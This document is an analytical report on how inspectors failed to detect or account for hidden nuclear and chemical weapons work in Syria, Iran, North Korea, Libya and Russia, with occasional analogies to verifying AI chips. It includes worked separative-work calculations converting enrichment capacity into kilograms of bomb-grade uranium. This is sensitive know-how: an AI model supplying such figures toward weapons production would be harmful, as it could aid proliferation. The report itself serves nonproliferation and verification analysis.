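Around 2001 Syria began to build a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern desert, with North Korean help. According to a US intelligence briefing in April 2008, it closely resembled the reactor at Yongbyon that had made North Korea's plutonium. Syrian builders hid its shape behind plain outer walls and a flat roof, so it looked like a large warehouse from above. They ran the cooling pipes underground to the river and put up no power lines, heavy fencing or air defences. The reactor had not started up, so it gave off no heat for satellites to detect.

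Israel obtained photographs of the building's interior, by most accounts from a Syrian official's computer in early 2007. They showed the top of a reactor vessel and the openings for fuel and control rods. American analysts compared the pictures with satellite images and agreed that the building held a reactor. Neither government told the IAEA. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, and Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018.

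Syria cleared the wreckage within weeks and put up a new building on the spot. The IAEA did not learn what the United States knew until April 2008, and its inspectors visited the site once, that June. They found particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the building had been an ordinary military one and the uranium came from Israeli bombs. The agency thought the bombs an unlikely source because the particles were of the wrong type. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

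ElBaradei criticised Israel for bombing first and the United States for withholding its evidence. An inspection in the summer of 2007 could have settled the question in a day, if Syria had allowed it. Israel evidently expected Syria to refuse or delay while the reactor moved closer to starting up, after which an attack could have spread radioactive material. The bombing destroyed the reactor but also much of the evidence. American officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating the plutonium. Nobody has publicly accounted for the fuel the reactor would have needed either.

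Inspectors got better access much later. In September 2025 the IAEA reported uranium particles in samples from one of three other places thought to be linked to the reactor. The government that took power in Syria in December 2024 said it had no information that would explain them.

### Iran's uranium after June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

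The IAEA estimated in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency worked out the rest from information from Iran and the plants' past output. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT to have enriched uranium to this level.

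Some of Iran's highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) describes regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, which the agency saw in satellite images but could not explain. According to an Associated Press account relayed in CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026), a truck carried 18 containers into the tunnels on 9 June 2025, four days before the attack. Grossi thought more than 200 kilograms was probably there, but called this a best estimate. Inspectors have not been able to check whether the agency's seals are still intact.

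The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power station. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that provided for diluting the enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but three weeks later Donald Trump declared it over. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. In its report of 13 November, quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted any.

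The gaps in the agency's knowledge differ in kind, as the table shows. The figures for uranium are from its June 2026 report.

| | Last known amount | What inspectors cannot now establish |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg, June 2025 | Where it is and how much survives |
| Uranium enriched up to 20 per cent | 184.1 kg, June 2025 | The same |
| Uranium enriched up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg, June 2025 | The same |
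| Centrifuges and their parts | No checks at the workshops since February 2021 | How many Iran has |
| The new plant at Isfahan | Declared in June 2025, never inspected | Its exact location and whether it holds nuclear material |
| Material from the old undeclared sites | None | Whether any remains |

Inspectors know that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but they don't know where it is. If Iran let them in, they could weigh what it showed them and compare the result with that figure. They might still struggle to explain a shortfall, because Iran could say that bombs had buried or scattered the rest, much as Iraq said it had destroyed its weapons without keeping records. The longer the inspectors are away, the less useful the figure becomes, since Iran could have enriched some of the uranium further or made more.

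Inspectors do not know how many centrifuges Iran has, so even after counting every machine Iran showed them, they would not know whether more existed. If a crisis interrupted a count of AI chips, inspectors would have a firm figure for the chips already registered but none for those acquired afterwards.

The inspectors also do not know where the new enrichment plant is. Diplomats have said they believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In late November ISIS reported unusually fast tunnelling at Bahjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute thought the site might be for missiles or other weapons but could not rule out a nuclear purpose, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

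Iran says its programme is peaceful and blames the attacks for the lack of inspections. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it said that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" as long as the threats continued. In November a deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not get access until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes.

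The IAEA replies that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement, and that Iran must report on its uranium even if the threats continue. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's November meeting. The agency's legal argument is strong, but Iran's practical concern is real, since a report on where the uranium is could give its enemies a list of targets. The agency has offered to discuss how to handle that information and has proposed a gradual return to inspections. Meanwhile, the US government is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

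## North Korea's enrichment plants, 1992–2026

In 1992 the IAEA concluded for the first time that North Korea was hiding nuclear material, in that case plutonium. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009 and has never let them back. Most of what outsiders know about its uranium enrichment comes from satellite images, its purchases abroad and what its government has chosen to show. North Korea itself revealed the first of its enrichment plants to three American visitors in November 2010.

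### The plutonium declaration of 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It submitted its first declaration to the IAEA on 4 May. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), North Korea declared that in spring 1990 staff at the Yongbyon nuclear centre had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods. That is far too little for a weapon. The rods came from a small reactor that had started up in 1986, and officials said the separation plant had processed fuel only once.

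Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium, and laboratories measured the americium-241 in the samples. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so the amount present later shows how much time has passed:

americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(years ÷ 14.3) − 1

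The ratio is about 5 per cent one year after separation, 10 per cent after two years and 16 per cent after three. If the only separation had been in spring 1990, samples from mid-1992 should all have had a ratio of roughly 10 per cent. The IAEA's results instead indicated separate runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Another test compared the finished plutonium with traces of plutonium left in the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. If both samples came from the same rods, their shares should have matched. They did not, so workers must have processed other fuel as well.

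North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought that North Korea's explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the results from the glove boxes. The samples also could not show how much plutonium was missing. The undeclared plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from an older research reactor, but could be several kilograms if it came from the newer reactor. Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or two weapons. He warned that such estimates might be too high, because no analyst wanted to guess too low.

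### The waste sites and the refused inspection

In autumn 1992 governments began to give the IAEA information about two waste sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared. The waste could have shown how much fuel the separation plant had processed. American satellites had photographed both sites over many years. Early pictures of one showed a concrete structure with a pattern of round and square holes, typical of waste stores beside Soviet-supplied research reactors. Later pictures showed it covered with earth and landscaping. The other site was a building about 150 metres from the separation plant. It had two storeys in early pictures but one in later pictures, because workers had piled earth around the lower floor. Trenches, possibly for pipes, had connected it to the plant.

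Inspectors had visited this building in September 1992 and seen an ordinary one-storey structure under military control. They had no equipment for finding a basement. A single recent photograph would not have helped them find one either, because the evidence was the difference between old and new photographs.

North Korea had earlier invited the agency to visit any site it liked, but now refused access to both. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the request relied on information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. It formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance on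 1 April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, days before it was due to take effect.

Inspectors had another chance to settle the question by examining the reactor's fuel. If North Korea had replaced much of the original fuel, the replacement rods would have spent less time in the reactor. In spring 1994 the agency asked to select a few hundred rods from known positions as workers unloaded them. North Korea refused and emptied the reactor with a faster machine that Western intelligence had not known about. By 2 June the agency could no longer tell where each rod had been in the reactor. Inspectors took only about two months in 1992 to find that the declaration was wrong, but they never established whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

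### Evidence for enrichment before 2010

North Korea had frozen its plutonium production under the 1994 agreement, but in October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. They said North Korean negotiators had admitted this, which North Korea denied. The agreement then collapsed. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* quotes President George W. Bush as saying in March 2003 that North Korea "was enriching uranium" while the agreement was in force.

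The public evidence for this was much weaker than the accusation, and each kind of evidence supported a narrower conclusion than analysts wanted to draw. It consisted mainly of purchases and contacts with the Khan network. In 2003 the authorities stopped a shipment of about 22 tonnes of German aluminium tubes that could have served as centrifuge casings. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2007 and 2008 North Korea handed over aluminium samples and some 18,000 pages of plutonium records to support its claims, and the Washington Post reported that American laboratories had found traces of enriched uranium on both.

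| Evidence | What it showed | What analysts inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with Khan | North Korea had sample centrifuges | It could build its own |
| Orders for tubes and other parts | It wanted centrifuge materials in quantity | It was building a plant |
| Particles on the samples and papers | They had been in contact with enriched uranium or something contaminated by it | North Korea had enriched the uranium |
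| A letter to the UN Security Council, September 2009 | The government claimed that its enrichment experiments had succeeded | Some centrifuges were running |

The particles could have come from second-hand Pakistani equipment, as most of the highly enriched particles in Iran apparently had. After Iraq, people were also wary of arguments based on aluminium tubes. In 2007 a senior US intelligence official told Congress that the agencies had only moderate confidence that the programme was continuing. North Korea did have an enrichment programme, as alleged in 2002, but nobody had publicly shown where it was or how many centrifuges it had.

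### Hecker's visit to Yongbyon

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon on 12 November 2010 with two Stanford colleagues, John Lewis and Robert Carlin. On all six of his earlier trips to North Korea, officials had denied that the country was enriching uranium. This time he had asked to see the enrichment technology they had announced in 2009. He expected a few small cascades, which are groups of centrifuges connected by pipes so that each stage enriches the uranium a little further.

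In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes looking down from an observation deck into two halls, each about 50 metres long, with more than a thousand centrifuges in neat rows. The control room would have suited a modern American plant. He later realised that this was the building where North Korea had made metal fuel rods for its plutonium reactor. He had been inside it in February 2008 to check that the fuel equipment was out of use, and workers had since completely rebuilt the interior.

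The chief process engineer told the visitors that superiors had ordered him to show them the plant. Under persistent questioning, he said that it had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades and a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. He also said that construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the inspectors, and had finished about 19 months later, a few days before the visit. The plant was supposedly making uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent as fuel for a small power reactor under construction nearby.

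Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running, though nothing he saw contradicted it. He had to estimate their size from the deck, and the guides hurried him past the control-room screens before he could read the figures. The engineer said that North Korea had made every component itself, but gave no concrete answer when Hecker asked about the machines for making rotors and bearings. The engineer also said the rotors were an iron alloy, which suggested Khan's more advanced design. The claimed capacity of four units a year per centrifuge was plausible for that design, compared with about one for Iran's older machines.

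### From separative work to bomb material

A separative work unit (SWU) measures how much a plant has to do to divide uranium into a part with more uranium-235 and a part with less. It is expressed in kilograms but is not a weight of uranium. The calculation gives each quantity of uranium a value that depends on its share of uranium-235, written here as x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

separative work = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed)

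The example below starts with natural uranium and produces one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It assumes that the waste contains 0.27 per cent uranium-235, the figure the engineer gave Hecker.

| | Kilograms | Uranium-235 | V(x) | Kilograms × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 90% | 1.7578 | 1.8 |
| Waste | 202.47 | 0.27% | 5.8799 | 1,190.5 |
| Feed | 203.47 | 0.711% | 4.8689 | 990.7 |

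The work per kilogram is 1.8 + 1,190.5 − 990.7, or about 202 units. A plant with 8,000 units a year could therefore make about 40 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year, which matches Hecker's estimate of the maximum. This is enough for one first weapon a year, with some left over. If the operators reduced the uranium-235 in the waste to 0.20 per cent, they would need less natural uranium but more work, about 227 units per kilogram, and could make only 35 kilograms a year.

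The plant's civilian purpose would not have prevented this. Almost two-thirds of the 202 units are needed to reach 3.5 per cent enrichment, the level North Korea said it wanted for reactor fuel. Hecker thought staff could readily reconnect the cascades to make bomb material, but that inspectors or instruments at the site could easily detect the change.

### Why the plant escaped notice

Satellites did detect the new reactor that North Korea was building at Yongbyon at the same time, which needed a foundation pit about 40 by 50 metres and 7 metres deep. *North Korea from 30,000 feet* (Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin, 2012) dates the first public images that suggested its construction to 4 November 2010, eight days before Hecker's visit. The centrifuges, however, were in an old building at a site where analysts expected trucks and construction, and satellite images showed little more than renovation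 and a blue roof. A centrifuge plant of this size also uses too little electricity to stand out. A hall full of AI chips could look just as unremarkable from outside, but it would use much more power and therefore give off more heat.

Hecker wrote that the plant had gone "undetected in the middle of the Yongbyon fuel fabrication site", though intelligence agencies may have known more than they published. Even if they did not, it is hard to know how long the plant would have stayed hidden, because North Korea decided when to show it. Outsiders deserve some credit for suspecting that a programme existed, which the visit confirmed, but they can't claim to have detected the plant. North Korea also chose to show a plant with a civilian explanation, so its disclosure was no evidence that this was the only one.

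The speed of construction suggested that North Korea had other sites. Iran had needed about 20 years to buy, build and run cascades of this size, and North Korea could hardly have developed a centrifuge, made 2,000 of them and learned to operate them in 19 months. Its engineers had probably made the parts in a workshop and tested cascades in a pilot plant elsewhere before they moved into the old fuel building. That doesn't imply a second full-size plant, since they could have stockpiled parts for years and tested only a few machines. But Hecker was most worried that a plant at least as large was already making bomb material elsewhere.

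### Kangson

The main candidate was a large hall that North Korea built in the early 2000s at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. In July 2018 the journalist Ankit Panda and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, publicly identified it as an enrichment plant. Panda reported that US intelligence had believed this for years. In 2020 Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, thought the hall was more likely a workshop that made centrifuge parts. The hall's exterior was poor evidence for either view, because both uses need a long hall and only a moderate amount of power.

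In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, among centrifuges at an unnamed site. Most analysts who compared the interior with the shape of the hall at Kangson and its newly built annex concluded that they matched. By June 2025 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, was referring to "the Kangson enrichment plant", in a statement quoted by Beyond Parallel, a Washington research project on Korea. Analysts had lacked such evidence in 2018, and it again came from North Korea itself. The photographs did not show when enrichment at Kangson began, so it remains uncertain whether this was the earlier site whose existence Hecker's visit suggested.

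### The plants in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders were much quicker to recognise the next plant. North Korea began constructing another building at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024, and in June 2025 Grossi said that its dimensions and features resembled those of Kangson. This time the building was new, stood at a closely watched site and had a shape that analysts already knew. On 3 June 2026, state media reported that Kim had visited a new plant, again without saying where. Five days later, Grossi told the IAEA's board that the interior was consistent with the building at Yongbyon (Davenport 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*).

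In a report dated 28 August, the IAEA identified this building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, with centrifuges on two floors and room for up to 28 cascades. It also saw signs that the annex at Kangson had been operating since January, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The table's cascade numbers for the older plants are estimates from Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026). The latest news comes from Grossi's statement to the board on 18 November, reported in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

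| | Cascades | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, first plant | About 12 | Shown to Hecker in 2010; a further extension was complete on the outside by late October 2026 |
| Yongbyon, second plant | Up to 28 | Matched to photographs of Kim's visit in June 2026 |
| Kangson | About 24 | Disputed until the photographs of 2024 |
| Kusong | Unknown | Unconfirmed |

The IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade has, how well they work or how much of the time they run. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, nevertheless estimated total capacity at 90,900 separative work units a year, more than 11 times what the engineer claimed in 2010. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) equates this to about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for 15 first-generation weapons.

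Scaling up from the six cascades of 2010 gives a roughly similar capacity. They supposedly had 8,000 units in total, so 64 cascades of the same kind would have about 85,000. This assumes that the engineer told Hecker the truth and that the newer cascades are like the old ones. VERTIC's figures work out to about 242 units of work per kilogram of uranium. At the 202 units calculated above, the same plants would make 450 kilograms.

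The number of sites is also disputed. Chung Dong-young, South Korea's unification minister, said in 2025 that North Korea had four working enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times. In March 2026 he named Kusong, in the north-west, as a third location, citing Grossi, who had not mentioned it. Chung's ministry then told NK News, for *What to make of Seoul's claims* (2026), that he had relied on a 2016 report by ISIS, the American research group. ISIS had suspected that an aircraft parts factory there had been a centrifuge plant, but had no information that it was still working as one. An expert quoted in The Korea Herald's *Debate grows over North Korea's 'third enrichment site'* doubted that North Korea would enrich uranium at such a well-known arms-making centre. That November, The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) still listed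 Kusong among the places where North Korea is believed to enrich uranium.

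## What Syria left out of its chemical weapons declaration, 2013–2026

Unlike North Korea, which has kept inspectors out since 2009, Syria let them in when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Other countries then destroyed all the declared chemicals they had removed from Syria. Inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete, but they did not find hidden bombs and rockets until May 2026, 17 months after President Bashar al-Assad fell from power.

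### Joining the convention after Ghouta

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of suburbs and farmland around Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives estimates of 1,144 to 1,466 deaths. UN investigators confirmed that sarin was used but had no authority to say who had used it. Syria blamed the rebels, while the United States blamed Assad's army and prepared to bomb Syria. The United States held off when Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons.

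Syria acceded to the convention on 14 September, and it took effect a month later, according to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the 152nd monthly report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's executive council and the UN Security Council gave Syria until mid-2014 to eliminate the whole programme. Syrian officials therefore had only weeks to list decades of work while fighting a war, so even an honest declaration would probably have contained mistakes.

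Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites. When the inspectors started work, AP reported that the arsenal was estimated at 1,000 tons. Much of it was separate ingredients for nerve agents, which the army would have mixed shortly before use.

While the war continued, Syrian staff disabled the production equipment as inspectors watched. Convoys then took the declared chemicals to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships carried them away, the last load in June 2014. An American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared in its original list and later corrections.

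### The Declaration Assessment Team

In 2014 the OPCW formed the Declaration Assessment Team, a small group of specialists, to find out whether Syria had declared everything. The team interviewed Syrian officials and scientists, asked for original records and took samples for outside laboratories to analyse. It also checked Syria's figures against each other. For example, if a plant had used enough raw material to make more agent than Syria had declared, officials had to explain the difference.

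UNSCOM had done similar work in Iraq, but it had its own aircraft and could arrive without warning. The OPCW team depended on Syria for visas, witnesses and documents. From 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's leading technical expert, and formal consultations stopped for more than a year.

Some of the early omissions concerned research and production. In 2014 Syria added laboratories and a plant for making the poison ricin to its declaration. Around the end of that year, inspectors took samples at a military research site where Syria had declared no nerve agent work. The samples contained traces of chemicals connected with the nerve agents sarin and VX. Syria had also listed one production plant as never used. In 2020 the OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, said samples and other evidence indicated that staff had made nerve agent there or loaded it into weapons. Later samples from large storage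 containers contained another undeclared agent.

The gaps in munitions and quantities of agent were potentially more serious. In August 2017 Reuters reported that inspectors could not account for at least 2,000 bomb casings designed for chemical agents. Syria said its forces had converted them into conventional bombs and then used or destroyed them. It also claimed to have used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of mustard agent for research, far more than inspectors thought any laboratory would need. Iraq had given similar explanations for its missing chemical bombs and growth media, and inspectors could not easily check those either.

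The table shows how slowly the team's list of open issues shrank. The figures for 2020 come from Al-Bab (2025), a blog on Arab politics, and those for 2021 from its earlier post *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) gives the count for June 2025. The last two rows use the OPCW's report of May 2026 and United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting.

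| | Open issues | Amendments and other events |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 19 | The OPCW's council gives Syria 90 days to resolve them |
| September 2021 | 20 | Syria has amended its declaration 17 times |
| June 2025 | 19 of 26 raised since 2014 | A new government is letting inspectors in |
| May 2026 | 19 of 26 | Inspectors find undeclared munitions |
| September 2026 | 19 | Syria has amended the declaration again, in June |

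The number of unresolved issues hardly changed because inspectors found new ones as they resolved old ones. It is also a poor measure of how much Syria was hiding, since one issue might concern a missing document and another several tonnes of chemical agent.

Syria sometimes blamed others for items that inspectors could not examine. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had struck al-Nasiriyah 1 a month earlier and destroyed two chlorine cylinders from the scene of the 2018 attack on the town of Douma. Syria had declared al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site, as a former production plant. Inspectors had examined the cylinders at another site and told Syria not to move them. Israel did bomb many military sites in Syria, so the claim may have been true, but it did not explain why the cylinders were at al-Nasiriyah 1.

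In July 2020 the council also demanded that Syria declare every chemical weapon it still had. Syria did none of what the council asked, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. The Assad government denied that it had used chemical weapons or was hiding any. Russia, its main ally, accused the OPCW of dragging out the case for political reasons. At the Security Council in September 2026, the Russian ambassador was still referring to "so-called concealed elements" of the programme, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

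Iraq's missing stockpiles had turned out not to exist, so some suspicion of the inspectors' list of gaps in Syria's declaration was reasonable. In 2016, the gaps alone could not establish that Syria was different. The attacks that followed provided much better evidence that it was.

### Sarin after the declared stock had gone

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. In October, a joint UN and OPCW investigation concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia rejected the conclusion and vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. In June 2018, the convention's members authorized the OPCW itself to identify attackers in Syria. Its investigators reported in 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin bombs on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, and a chlorine cylinder on 25 March.

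Rights groups have documented well over 200 chemical attacks under Assad, according to Arab News. Most involved chlorine, which waterworks and factories use every day. A chlorine attack violates the convention, but it isn't evidence that a state kept part of an old arsenal, because the attackers could have bought the gas for an ordinary purpose.

Sarin has no such civilian use. The last declared chemicals had left Syria almost three years before the attacks of 2017, so the air force was using sarin that Syria had either kept or made since. The joint investigation found that the makers of the Khan Shaykhun sarin had most likely used an ingredient from Syria's original stock. This suggests that Syria held back some of that stock in 2013, though a laboratory that repeated the old process might have produced an ingredient with similar impurities.

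The attacks also could not show how much Syria still had, because sarin for a handful of bombs could have come from a small remnant or from a reserve of many tonnes. Similarly, the discovery of a large AI model trained in breach of an agreement would not show whether its developers had used hidden chips or secretly borrowed declared ones.

Russia objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples collected by others, and it suggested that someone had set off the sarin on the ground. The first objection was fair, because fighting had kept the investigators away and they could not control who handled the samples. But samples supplied by the Syrian government also contained sarin. Russia also pointed out, correctly, that the extremist group Islamic State had used chemical weapons. OPCW investigators blamed the group for a mustard gas attack in 2015. But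 neither Islamic State nor the other rebels had the aircraft that dropped the bombs on Ltamenah.

### Sites, papers and witnesses after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and Israel soon bombed several sites where it believed he had kept chemical weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes the Israeli foreign minister as saying that the strikes were meant to keep the weapons from "the hands of radicals". The strikes may have done that, but they also made it harder to learn what had been there, as Israel's 2007 bombing of the reactor at Al Kibar had.

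In February 2025 Arias flew to Damascus and met the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa. The OPCW said the meeting marked a break with "11 years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). OPCW inspectors began visiting sites in March. The organisation had information about more than 100 places that might have had a role in the programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared.

By May 2026, the inspectors had visited more than 20 places and thought at least four might have belonged in the declaration. At one site, someone had buried barrels, which had since decayed. Samples taken in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples taken in January 2026 contained a second one. The OPCW's report does not name either agent.

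The new government also handed over papers and helped inspectors find former staff, which the old government had largely avoided. In November 2025 the new government counted more than 6,000 documents and at least nine interviews, according to Ammon News. By its count, it had supplied more than 60,000 pages by June 2026 and more than 100,000 by November, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The OPCW has to scan and analyse the papers before it can say what they prove.

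The Syrian government was cooperating but could not secure everything. 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area, and the army had to investigate. In March 2026 the OPCW withdrew its staff from Syria because the war between the United States, Israel and Iran had made the region too dangerous. The staff returned in the spring.

In early May a team visited several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak, 2026) gives the Syrian count as 54 bombs of the kind used at Ltamenah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions of the kind used at Ghouta. Syrian officials also reported ingredients for sarin and said they had detained 18 suspects, including senior officers and former scientists.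 SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, highlighted another find, a stabilising chemical that investigators had already linked to the sarin used in both attacks.

The new government had an obvious interest in blaming the old one. Its own teams had searched for months, and it supplied most of the documents and witnesses. But OPCW inspectors saw the weapons at the sites, and the munitions matched those investigators had described years earlier. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, Arias said the find confirmed doubts his staff had held since 2014.

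Russia welcomed the new government's cooperation but asked how anyone could be sure who had left the weapons there, since armed groups had held much of the country during the war. That doubt is much less convincing for dozens of aircraft bombs found with papers about the state's own programme than it would be for a single shell in a former rebel town. The find did not establish whether officials had left existing weapons out of the declaration in 2013 or built them afterwards, and the OPCW has not published a date.

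In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents to its declaration. In August OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of 42 of the bombs at Al-Qutayfah, near Damascus. These were category three weapons, which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) describes as unfilled munitions and the equipment for releasing chemicals. It was the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified since 2014. Syria had counted 54 bombs, and the OPCW has not announced the destruction of any of the rockets.

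An empty bomb is evidence that a state planned to use chemical agents, but finding one does not reduce the tonnes of agent still missing. Even if all 54 bombs came from the 2,000 casings that Syria said it had converted, they would make up less than 3 per cent of those casings. The old government may have converted the rest, as it claimed.

On 9 July the OPCW's council restored Syria's rights to reward it for cooperating, although Syria's declaration was still incomplete. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete everything demanded in 2020 first, and in May the OPCW had reported that Syria had completed none of it. But in November 2025 the members had allowed the council to consider any progress.

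*OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency, gives the newest account of the search. On 24 November Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, told the convention's members that earlier that month a team had found what seemed to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. She and Syrian ministers had agreed to work faster. But Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told an interviewer in May that he did not expect Syria ever to have "a 100-percent accurate declaration". War, air strikes and the old government's secrecy have probably destroyed evidence that Syria cannot replace, however willing it is to cooperate.

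### Libya's shells and Russia's Novichok agents

Libya's new rulers corrected a chemical weapons declaration before Syria's did. Libya joined the convention in early 2004, as it gave up its banned weapons, and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,000 empty bombs. Its openness impressed other governments. In late 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, the new authorities reported several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that his government had left out. OPCW inspectors saw the shells in January 2012 at Ruwagha, the desert depot that also held the declared stock, and Libya destroyed them within about two years.

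The shells were a small part of the Libyan arsenal and had little military value compared with what Libya gave up. But they were loaded, unlike the empty bombs it had declared, and inspectors had worked in the country for seven years without finding them. Gaddafi's officials might have kept the shells deliberately or overlooked them, and the shells themselves are not evidence of either.

Russia's government has not changed, and the evidence that its declaration was incomplete comes from the use of a weapon, as it did in Syria in 2017. On 27 September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons, almost 40,000 tonnes. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner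 found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. In 2020 the opposition politician Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with a related agent.

Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents in secret, and Vil Mirzayanov, one of the chemists, revealed the programme in 1992. Russia did not declare the programme when it joined the convention. The convention's lists of chemicals did not include these agents at the time of the Salisbury attack, and its members added them only in 2019. Russia still had to declare the programme, because the convention covers any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

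The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison used in Salisbury and noted its high purity, but did not identify who had made it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence and charged three of its officers. Russia denied involvement and said that several other countries had studied these agents. Its claim about other countries is plausible, since defence laboratories make small samples of them to test protective equipment, but Britain also had evidence of the officers' movements.

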